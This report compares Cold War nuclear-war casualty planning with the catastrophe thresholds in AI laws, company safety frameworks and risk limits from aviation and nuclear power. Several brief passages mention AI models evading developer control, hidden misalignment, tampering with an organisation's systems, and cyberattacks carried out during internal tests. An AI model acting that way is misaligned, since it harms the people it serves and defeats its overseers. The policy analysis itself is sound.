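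Cases in which a government had a strong reason to attack but held back are more informative. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and kept the war small. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub attribute this restraint to the caution that nuclear weapons produce, but accept that it was a close call and that luck may have helped. Payne cites a former Indian army chief, Shankar Roychowdhury, who said that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had deterred India from attacking after the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008. His testimony is better evidence than restraint alone because it comes from the side that held back. It supports the claim that a fairly small arsenal can deter a much larger country, but it does not show how many Indian deaths the government had in mind, or whether anyone in Delhi had worked out a number.

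## What losses of its own did the United States call unacceptable?

A 1963 Pentagon paper described 30 million American deaths as unacceptably high, which is the closest American officials came to naming a number. The figure did not work as a limit, because even with the forces the paper proposed, about 81 million Americans would have died in a nuclear war. Officials judged protective measures by their cost and the likely Soviet response. None appears to have set a limit on the yearly chance of war.

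These judgements resemble a limit on AI risk more closely than the criterion for Soviet losses does, because they concern harm to the officials' own people, which the officials wanted to keep low. This comparison is an inference based on the similarity of the two problems.

### Thirty million deaths

The Pentagon paper of 31 August 1963 considered whether the United States could build a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's national security staff summarised its answer in a comment that the State Department has published. Even if the United States had 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion worth of added defences, he wrote, the Soviets could cause "an unacceptably high level of U.S. casualties; i.e.: 30 million". Kaysen used "casualties" and "fatalities" for the same figures elsewhere, so he almost certainly meant deaths. Thirty million was about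 14 percent of the 210 million people Pentagon analysts expected to live in the United States in 1970.

This is weak evidence of a threshold. Thirty million was the number of deaths that would still occur even with a very expensive programme, and calling it too high does not imply that 20 million would have been acceptable. The wording may also be Kaysen's rather than the Pentagon's.

The paper did not recommend spending whatever it took to get American deaths below 30 million. The 250 extra Minutemen it proposed would have reduced deaths from 84.5 million to 81 million if the country had adequate fallout shelters and enough warning to hit Soviet forces first. They would have cost about a billion dollars, or roughly $290 for each life saved. The Pentagon thought this gain worthwhile, while Kaysen thought it fairly small. Neither objected that 81 million was far above the level the paper had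 just called unacceptable.

McNamara's draft to the president that November required the ability to kill 68 million Soviet citizens, more than twice the American figure. The two numbers are compatible, since a cautious planner assumes that the enemy can bear more losses than his own country. McNamara's private standard was much stricter. According to Shapley's biography of him, *Promise and Power* (2013), he decided during the Cuban missile crisis that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. That standard could guide a president in a crisis, but it was little use for planning defences, because no programme was certain to stop every warhead.

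### The briefing of September 1963

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret group under the National Security Council, reported each year on what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes the 1958 report, which projected that 50 million of 179 million Americans would die but that the "balance of strength" would still favour the United States. A related study in 1959 used the official definition of prevailing in a war, which required the country to "survive as a nation" but set no minimum number of survivors.

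For its *Oral Report* (1963), the Net Evaluation Subcommittee simulated two wars for each year from 1964 to 1968, one started by the Soviet Union and one by the United States. The report estimated that a Soviet first strike would kill 93 million Americans in 1964, rising to 134 million in 1968. If the United States struck first in 1964, it estimated that 63 million Americans would die.

A US first strike would have destroyed most of the Soviet force. Only 108 Soviet weapons would have reached the United States, compared with 409 in a Soviet first strike, and their combined yield would have fallen from 2,584 megatons to 662. The attack would have been about three-quarters smaller, but American deaths would have fallen by only a third. The Soviets would have aimed their remaining weapons at cities, and the first weapons to hit the largest cities do the most harm, as the Pentagon's curve for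 Soviet deaths also showed.

The subcommittee also examined a missile defence around 23 cities with 69 million inhabitants. The Soviets could exhaust it with about 3,600 warheads and other objects, then kill 63 million of those people. They could also bypass it by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended areas, and the fallout drifting in would kill 47 million. Fallout shelters would have saved 30 million people from the second attack but very few from the first, because blast caused most of the deaths in it.

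General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told Kennedy in a briefing on 12 September that if nuclear war broke out there was "no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage", according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). He did not define unacceptable damage in that remark, but the lowest American death toll in the yearly simulations was 63 million, for 1964.

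Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. Johnson thought nuclear war was now impossible "if rational men control governments". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was less sure, because a government that believed neither side would use nuclear weapons might be tempted to push the other too far. Johnson and Rusk disagreed about the chance of war, but neither is on record as giving a figure for it. The subcommittee had not estimated it either, and deliberately did not define the events that led to its simulated wars.

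The briefing changed little in the war plan, which kept its options for striking first. Soon afterwards, McNamara persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to abolish the subcommittee. He said other offices did its work better, but the subcommittee had also given the armed services a way to reach the White House without going through him.

### Kent's method

General Glenn Kent's work had helped to turn McNamara away from damage limiting. His study, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), compared shelters, missile defence, bomber defence and strikes on Soviet weapons before they could be launched. For each measure, the analysts plotted the share of Americans who would survive attacks of different sizes. They then looked for the cheapest combination that would save a given share of the population.

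The table gives their results for shelters alone, against 400 Soviet missiles aimed at cities and a further attack on military targets. The last column, calculated from the others, is the extra cost per additional survivor compared with the row above.

| Shelter programme | Total cost | Share of Americans surviving | Cost per additional survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shelters | $0 | 30% | |
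| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | $4 |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | $195 |
| Fallout spaces plus blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | $825 |
| Fallout spaces plus blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | $1,480 |

Kent's analysts bought the full set of fallout shelter spaces first. After that, they chose missile defence over blast shelters because it saved about as many lives for the same money and also protected factories. They added bomber defences in the same cities because the Soviets could otherwise send bombers to cities defended only against missiles.

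The study also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cancel these gains. Without new US shelters, they needed 100 working missiles to reduce the surviving population to half. The number rose to 450 with full fallout shelters, 770 with a $23.2 billion programme of shelters and defences, and 830 with a $35.9 billion programme. The last $12.7 billion would therefore have forced the Soviets to add only 60 missiles, so the United States would have spent about $210 million for each missile the Soviets added.

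The Department of Defense's follow-up, *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), focused on this competition. It estimated how much the United States would have to spend, for every dollar the Soviets spent on killing Americans, to keep a given share of the population alive. The deputy defence secretary's instructions left the "appropriate level of expenditures" to judgement after officials had seen the results. Kent's method could therefore identify the cheapest way to save 60 percent of the population, but it could not determine whether losing the other 40 percent was acceptable.

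### What each life would cost

In November 1965, McNamara told President Johnson in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* that the Soviets could always prevent the United States from reducing its deaths below "some tens of millions".

His staff estimated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war in 1975 under several programmes, against each of two Soviet forces. The expected force, extrapolated from intelligence estimates, had 740 intercontinental missiles. The enlarged force represented a large Soviet response to an American missile defence, and had 1,550 missiles and missile defences around 25 Soviet cities. The costs cover 1966 to 1975, and the programmes that defend cities also include bomber defences and extra offensive missiles.

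| US programme | Soviet force | Cost of assured destruction | Added cost of damage limiting | US deaths if Soviets strike first | US deaths if US strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved civil defence | Expected | $16.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 130–135 million | 95–105 million |
| Full fallout shelters | Expected | $16.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 110–115 million | 80–85 million |
| Missile defence of 20 cities | Expected | $16.8 billion | $28.1 billion | 80–95 million | 25–40 million |
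| Missile defence of 47 cities | Expected | $16.8 billion | $35.7 billion | 50–80 million | 20–30 million |
| Missile defence of 20 cities | Enlarged | $28.5 billion | $24.8 billion | 105–110 million | 35–55 million |
| Missile defence of 47 cities | Enlarged | $28.5 billion | $32.3 billion | 75–100 million | 25–40 million |

The cost per life saved can be calculated from the table, though McNamara did not do so. Using the middle of each range for a Soviet first strike, full shelters would save 20 million more people than the approved programme for an extra $2.2 billion, or $110 each. Defending 20 cities would save another 25 million for $24.5 billion, or $980 each. Extending the defence to 47 cities would save 22.5 million more for $7.6 billion, or about $340 each.

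The last step is cheaper than the one before it, which is odd because McNamara told Johnson that successive additions to a damage-limiting force bring diminishing gains. Development costs that don't depend on the number of cities may explain some of the difference. On these figures, a government willing to pay to defend 20 cities had good reason to defend 47.

Missile defence would save fewer lives for the money if the Soviets built the enlarged force only in response to it. In that case, the United States could buy shelters alone, spend $20.4 billion including assured destruction, and expect about 112.5 million deaths. Or it could defend 20 cities, spend $53.3 billion, and expect about 107.5 million deaths. The extra $32.9 billion would save 5 million people at about $6,600 each, almost seven times the cost without a Soviet response. The cost per life saved rises less for defending 47 cities,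 from about $680 to $1,600 relative to shelters alone. If the Soviets were going to build the larger force anyway, these comparisons would not apply, and the table has no estimate for shelters alone against that force.

The estimated deaths after an American first strike also depended heavily on assumptions. With 47 cities defended and the expected Soviet force, the estimate was 20 to 30 million deaths. It rose to 30–45 million if American missiles had an aiming error 50 percent larger than assumed, and to 45–65 million if the Soviets launched their ready missiles on warning. Even if the United States struck first, the most expensive programme might not have kept deaths below the 30 million that the 1963 paper called unacceptable.

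McNamara advised Johnson not to commit to any particular level of damage limiting against the Soviet Union. For civil defence, he asked only to extend the approved programme, at $184 million for 1967. He left out the full shelter programme, although it would have saved lives more cheaply than anything else in the table.

McNamara was more hopeful about defence against China, which had tested two nuclear devices but had no long-range missiles. His staff estimated that 25 Chinese missiles might kill 12 million Americans in the late 1970s, and that a light defence costing $8.2 billion could reduce this to between zero and 2 million. That is about $750 per life saved, much more than for the shelters, but he expected the defence to remain highly effective until at least 1980. He therefore discussed avoiding "any substantial damage" from China while accepting that the Soviet Union could kill tens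 of millions, so his standard depended on what protection could achieve. He put off the decision to deploy this defence as well.

### The chance of war

All these prices assume that a war takes place. The expected cost of saving a life with shelters was $1,100 if the chance of war over the ten years was 10 percent, and $11,000 if it was 1 percent. McNamara needed at least a rough estimate of that chance to decide whether shelters were worth buying, but in his memorandum he wrote only that the American deterrent made general war "unlikely".

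The chance of war matters even more for a limit on risk. If only a nuclear war could cause a loss as large as d\*, then

**P(loss ≥ d\*) = P(war) × P(loss ≥ d\* given war).**

The calculations of Kent, the subcommittee and McNamara's staff all concern the last term, the probability that a nuclear war would cause unacceptable damage. If General Johnson was right that such damage was unavoidable in a nuclear war, that probability was close to one, and the yearly risk of unacceptable damage was almost the same as the yearly risk of nuclear war. To keep the risk of unacceptable damage below one in 1,000 a year, officials would have had to keep the risk of war below about the same level. They tried to make war less likely through deterrence, but no official seems to have said how unlikely it had to be.

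Two numbers from the period are estimates of risk, not limits on it. Kaysen's one in 64 was the chance of the worst case the Pentagon used for planning, not the chance of war. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis had seemed to him to be between one in three and even. He was describing a danger he had already faced, and he did not say what odds he would have refused to accept.

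The Pentagon did set a numerical limit on a narrower danger, the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1968 it required that the chance be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million if the weapon was in a crash or fire. If 30,000 weapons each just met the first requirement, the chance of such a detonation over their lifetimes would be about 3 in 100,000. Engineers could work towards these limits by testing components and adding independent safety devices, but they had no comparable way to test whether two governments would go to war.

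## What limits on AI catastrophe are written into law and company policy?

The AI laws of California and New York define how many casualties make a catastrophe, but neither sets a maximum probability for one. The European Union's code of practice lets companies decide both the level of harm and its maximum probability. Researchers who scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers in 2025 found none that paired a level of harm with a maximum acceptable probability. None of these texts has a limit like the one the Pentagon set in 1968, which capped the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation at one in a billion.

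### The Seoul commitments

Most of the company policies go back to May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East and Zhipu from Asia.

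Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, sets out the main promises. Each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. It would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. If the limit is written as P(harm ≥ d\*) ≤ p\*, the commitments let each company choose the level of harm d\* and its maximum probability p\*. They fixed the consequence of exceeding the limit, which is stricter than anything in the state laws that followed.

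In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, which could have prevented companies from choosing lax ones. But the American state laws and the EU code still let companies set their own thresholds.

The companies were supposed to release their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of that year and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, that had promised one but had not published it.

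### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to serious harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

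- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The severity level is precise but covers a very wide range of harm, from 51 serious injuries with no deaths to human extinction. It applies to each incident separately, so ten incidents that each injured 40 people would not qualify.

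"Material" is much less precise. If one developer puts the chance of such an incident at one in 50 and another at one in 10,000, the definition gives no way to tell whether either risk is material. It also doesn't specify a period, so it's unclear whether to count the risk over a year or over the life of the model. And it concerns one developer at a time. If five developers each ran an independent risk of one in 1,000 a year, the public would face a risk of about one in 200 a year.

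SB 53 does not ban models that pose a catastrophic risk, so these gaps matter less than they would under a ban. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" mainly determines what developers must assess and disclose. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group.

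New York's law has the same severity level as SB 53. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than SB 53 in some ways, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days and setting fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The act also specifies that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

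An earlier version of the New York bill came closer to stating a probability. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, "probable" means more likely than not, which would exclude nearly every risk people worry about. But lawyers often use the phrase to describe causation rather than odds, so the drafters may not have meant it that way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version uses California's definition.

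### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and then decide whether to keep developing, selling or using it.

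The criteria are normally risk tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, depend on the model's capabilities, and be set before the company assesses the model. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the tiers need safety margins, and that a signatory must take corrective action at once if a risk is unacceptable.

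Of these texts, the code is closest to a nuclear regulator's procedure. Its main contribution is to make companies define acceptable risk before they see their test results. However, as CSET also notes, each company decides how much risk it will accept. If two companies tested equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other proceed without either breaking the code.

### Federal proposals in 2026

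OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for US federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the definitions of thresholds or the methods of measurement. Policymakers would have to write most of the definitions.

Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. It would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

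Unlike SB 53, this proposal includes ways to stop a release. In one version, if a company's risk assessment or an outside evaluation found that its models posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards, a government agency could fine the company, forbid it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. But aviation engineers must meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, while the proposal uses only the word "significant". The comparison also fails because Anthropic suggests that, to prevent overreach, the agency might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. It would then depend on the company or the evaluator to call the risk significant, and both would have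 to interpret the word for themselves.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control of the pace of development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Inspectors could easily verify a waiting period, and they would not need to agree on the chance of disaster to enforce it. But the right length depends on how dangerous the new model is, so setting it would still require assessing the risk.

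Amodei also objects to treating AI as having a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on what developers do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". This is a fair point against fatalism but not against a numerical limit. Aviation has a limit because engineers can change the probability of a crash. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions Amodei's optimism and considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". Without a figure for "very small", it is hard to tell how much the two disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as opposed to how much risk there is.

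Both support keeping ordinary liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Like "material", "reasonable" has no numerical threshold, but courts have given it meaning over many thousands of cases. They would have few chances to do the same for catastrophes, and a company could not pay for the largest ones.

### How SaferAI scored the company frameworks

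*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is by researchers at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

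Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13. Almost all the others were below 10. The criteria asked whether the company had:

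- described its tolerance for each type of risk, at least in words
- expressed the tolerance as a product of severity and probability
- sought outside guidance or public input, and justified any departure from industry norms.

Companies did best on the first, where eight of the twelve scored at least 25 percent and Meta scored 75 percent. None scored above 10 percent on the second, and almost all scored zero on the third.

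The low scores were partly a result of the method. The researchers chose an aspirational standard and checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. A company that announced a reckless tolerance of one in ten would have scored higher than one that promised to keep the risk "very low". The second criterion is also questionable if taken literally. A one percent chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same product of probability and severity, one expected death, but most regulators would want to treat them differently. A separate probability for each level of severity would be more useful. Still, the finding that no company stated a probability doesn't depend on the scoring.

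### What the five largest developers wrote

The wording below for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta comes from the 2025 versions of their policies that SaferAI examined. The companies may have revised these policies since.

OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and committed to halting development at the Critical level if its safeguards were inadequate. A model would cross one threshold, for speeding up AI research, if it produced a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

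Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and linked them to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but did not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It declined to set risk acceptance criteria for the levels that cover misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) because those levels were still exploratory. It was more specific about protecting its models from theft, for which it used a published scale of security levels from the RAND Corporation.

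Meta listed catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and described how an attacker might cause them. It promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and mitigations failed. xAI's severity level of a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage covered only misuse. It did not specify a tolerance for loss of control, and said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

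Several of these thresholds measure risk against what is already available. Under Meta's rule, a model that made an attack easier would not cross the threshold if attackers could do the same without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' weaker safeguards. This is sensible for a single company, because holding back a model saves few lives if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if five companies release similar models one after another, the last four can each claim to have added almost no risk, even though a ceiling on total risk would have to count all five models.

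Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February, and the latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It relies heavily on published risk reports, with a process for outside review. The *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August states its main conclusions in words. It describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed as "very unlikely".

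Reasoning of this kind is hard to check. The "very unlikely" conclusion rests on four narrower claims, two rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". If each line of evidence independently halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would cut the odds sixteenfold, but if all four reflected the same observation, they would only halve them. In 1963, Carl Kaysen could challenge the Pentagon's worst case by assigning odds to its six parts and multiplying them, but verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" can't be multiplied.

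The same report raised one rating, which covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three models carried out during internal tests. The company deserves credit for publishing a change that made it look worse, but an outsider cannot tell from the two labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

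One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is numerical. It is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a share filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up are both measures of the pace of research, which is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. It is still hard enough to measure that Anthropic had to judge for itself whether it had met the threshold.

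### Severity, probability and who decides

The table puts the main texts side by side. The company entries, including Anthropic's, are from the 2025 frameworks.

| Text | Severity level | Probability limit | Who judges | Consequence of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Left to each company | Left to each company | The company | No development or deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to each company | Left to each company, usually as capability tiers | The company | Corrective action before proceeding |
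| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | The company | Assessment and disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | The company | Assessment and disclosure |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | In line with California | "Significant" | The company or an outside evaluator | Possible fines or limits on deployment |
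| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | "Highly unlikely" that users can consistently get dangerous help | The company | Pause in training stronger models |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | The company | Halt in development at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm" | "Heightened risk" | The company | Stronger security "recommended" |
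| xAI | Over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion (misuse only) | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" | The company | Possible temporary shutdown |
| Meta | A list of outcomes | "Moderate" | The company | Halt in development if mitigations fail |

Every text in the table leaves the probability vague. The two state laws, OpenAI and xAI give figures for severity, and Anthropic's proposal uses California's. The other texts describe severity in words or leave it to the companies.

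Severity likely gets a number more often than probability partly because people can observe it. After an accident, officials can count the casualties and decide whether the developer had to report it. The probability remains an estimate even then, since one disaster doesn't show whether the chance had been one in ten or one in a million. State law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because both states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A broken promise to keep risk below one in 10,000 is easier to prove than a broken promise to keep it "low".

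The limits with the strictest consequences are the least clearly defined. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to build a model that crossed their thresholds, but they could set those thresholds at any level they chose. California defines an exact severity level but mostly uses it to decide what companies must document.

### Where the severity levels came from

Few of the drafters explained their figures. The findings at the start of SB 53 cover innovation, transparency and the dangers of AI, but give no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. An earlier draft set the level at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. By 11 September 2025 the figure was 50 and the dollar amount was still $1 billion, according to another Assembly analysis.

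The casualty and dollar figures therefore probably did not come from one calculation. If 100 casualties were equivalent to $1 billion in damage, each death or serious injury would be worth $10 million. Halving the casualty figure to 50 raised that to $20 million. A legislature that had started from a value per casualty would have halved the dollar figure too. xAI's level also implies $10 million per death and is close to that of the earlier California draft, though it is unclear whether either borrowed from the other. OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars imply roughly $100 million per casualty.

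Others have copied California's level. New York adopted the definition when it aligned its law with California's, and Anthropic recommended it for federal law as "consistent with existing US state law". A shared definition lets a company do one assessment for several governments, but agreement among these texts is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number. As for the companies, SaferAI found that none of the twelve had documented how it set its risk tolerance.

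A low severity threshold makes sense in a disclosure law, because officials want to learn from an accident that injures 60 people before one kills 60,000. It would be less suitable for a ban. The 55 million deaths in McNamara's 1964 criterion are about a million times California's threshold, and no single probability limit would suit both.

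## What chance of AI catastrophe has been called tolerable, and on what grounds?

The laws and company policies don't set a highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, but a few researchers have proposed one. For the chance that AI kills everyone, their figures range from one in 10,000 for each new model to 97 percent for a single decision to launch superintelligence. Most are far looser than the limits that regulators set for aircraft and reactors. Much of the difference between the figures comes from how researchers derive them. Some start from the safety records of other industries, while others ask how much wealth or extra life AI would have to bring to justify the risk.

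### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, look to other industries for guidance and cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators explain in their guidance how they reached it. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which left one accident in ten million hours for all the systems together. They then supposed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

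**1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.**

The accident rate was observed, but the figure of a hundred ways to fail was an assumption, described in the guidance as arbitrary. The limit also applies to each type of failure separately, so the total risk allowed for the whole aircraft is about a hundred times the familiar figure.

Aircraft don't always meet the limit. A flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet of 387 after about 22 months of service. Even if every aircraft had flown ten hours a day throughout, the fleet would have logged only about 2.6 million hours, so this kind of failure happened at least 700 times as often as the limit allowed. Boeing had classed a malfunction of the system as less than catastrophic, so it didn't hold the system to the strictest standard.

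In 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island and public consultation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. The Commission judged that people could ignore an addition that small. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal for accidental death was at most 5 in 10 million a year. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many fields, points out that regulators still use 1980s death rates as the baseline.

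The commission also uses a limit of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Japan uses the same limit, while France, Russia, Canada and Finland allow one in 100,000. For a large release of radioactive material, the American limit is a hundred times looser than the French and Russian ones. These countries have much the same engineering knowledge, so the differences probably reflect different judgements about how cautious to be.

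Nuclear power has a long enough record to test such figures roughly. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them melted down in the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the reactors predate the limit and a single tsunami led to three of the meltdowns. Still, it suggests that the limit was the right order of magnitude for what the industry could achieve.

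Britain also compared nuclear risks with familiar ones. In 1988 its safety regulator judged that workers in dangerous trades would accept a yearly chance of death of at most about one in 1,000. It set the limit for the public at one in 10,000, which was close to the risk of dying on the roads. It considered one in a million a risk that people disregard in everyday life. All three are round numbers, and a regulator could have defended figures two or three times higher or lower.

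Under the ALARP rule, which goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner's death, an operator whose risk falls between the two British limits can refuse a precaution only if it costs grossly more than its benefits are worth. The rule would be very demanding for AI. A precaution that halved a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would save 400,000 expected lives a year, worth $4 trillion at the $10 million per life that American economists often use. The developer could refuse the precaution only if it cost far more than that.

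Experts from nuclear power and aviation discussed these limits with AI developers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the meeting, summarizes this part of the discussion under the warning "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and that general-purpose systems have too many uses for anyone to estimate the risk easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

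That reply is fair, but the analogy has a more specific problem, which is that aviation regulators divided up an observed accident rate, and nobody has observed a rate of AI catastrophes. The nuclear limits for individual deaths avoid this difficulty because they are based on how often people die of other causes, and anyone can apply the same method to AI.

### One person's risk and everyone's

Applied to human extinction, the American goal would limit the yearly risk to 5 in 10 million, or one in 2 million, and the British limit for the public would allow one in 10,000. But both rules protect an individual who lives near a plant, and they don't account for how many people would die together. If a few thousand neighbours each face a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, less than one death is expected a year. A one-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction gives everyone on Earth that same chance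 of dying, but the expected deaths are 800,000 a year.

Regulators often add a second limit for large accidents. British nuclear regulators want the chance of an accident that kills a hundred or more people to be below one in 100,000 a year at any site. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams, lowers the acceptable probability of a failure in proportion to the number of people it would kill. Its guideline allows about one expected death per dam every thousand years. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would allow a yearly chance of about one in 8 trillion.

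The bureau did not intend its guideline to cover extinction, and nobody could show that any technology met such a limit. Still, the result shows that "the standard of other industries" could mean one in 10,000 or one in 8 trillion. The calculation also leaves out people who would never be born, and counting them would make the limit even stricter.

### Three in a million

The best-known limit on the chance of destroying the world is three in a million. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, supposedly set it before the first atomic test in July 1945.

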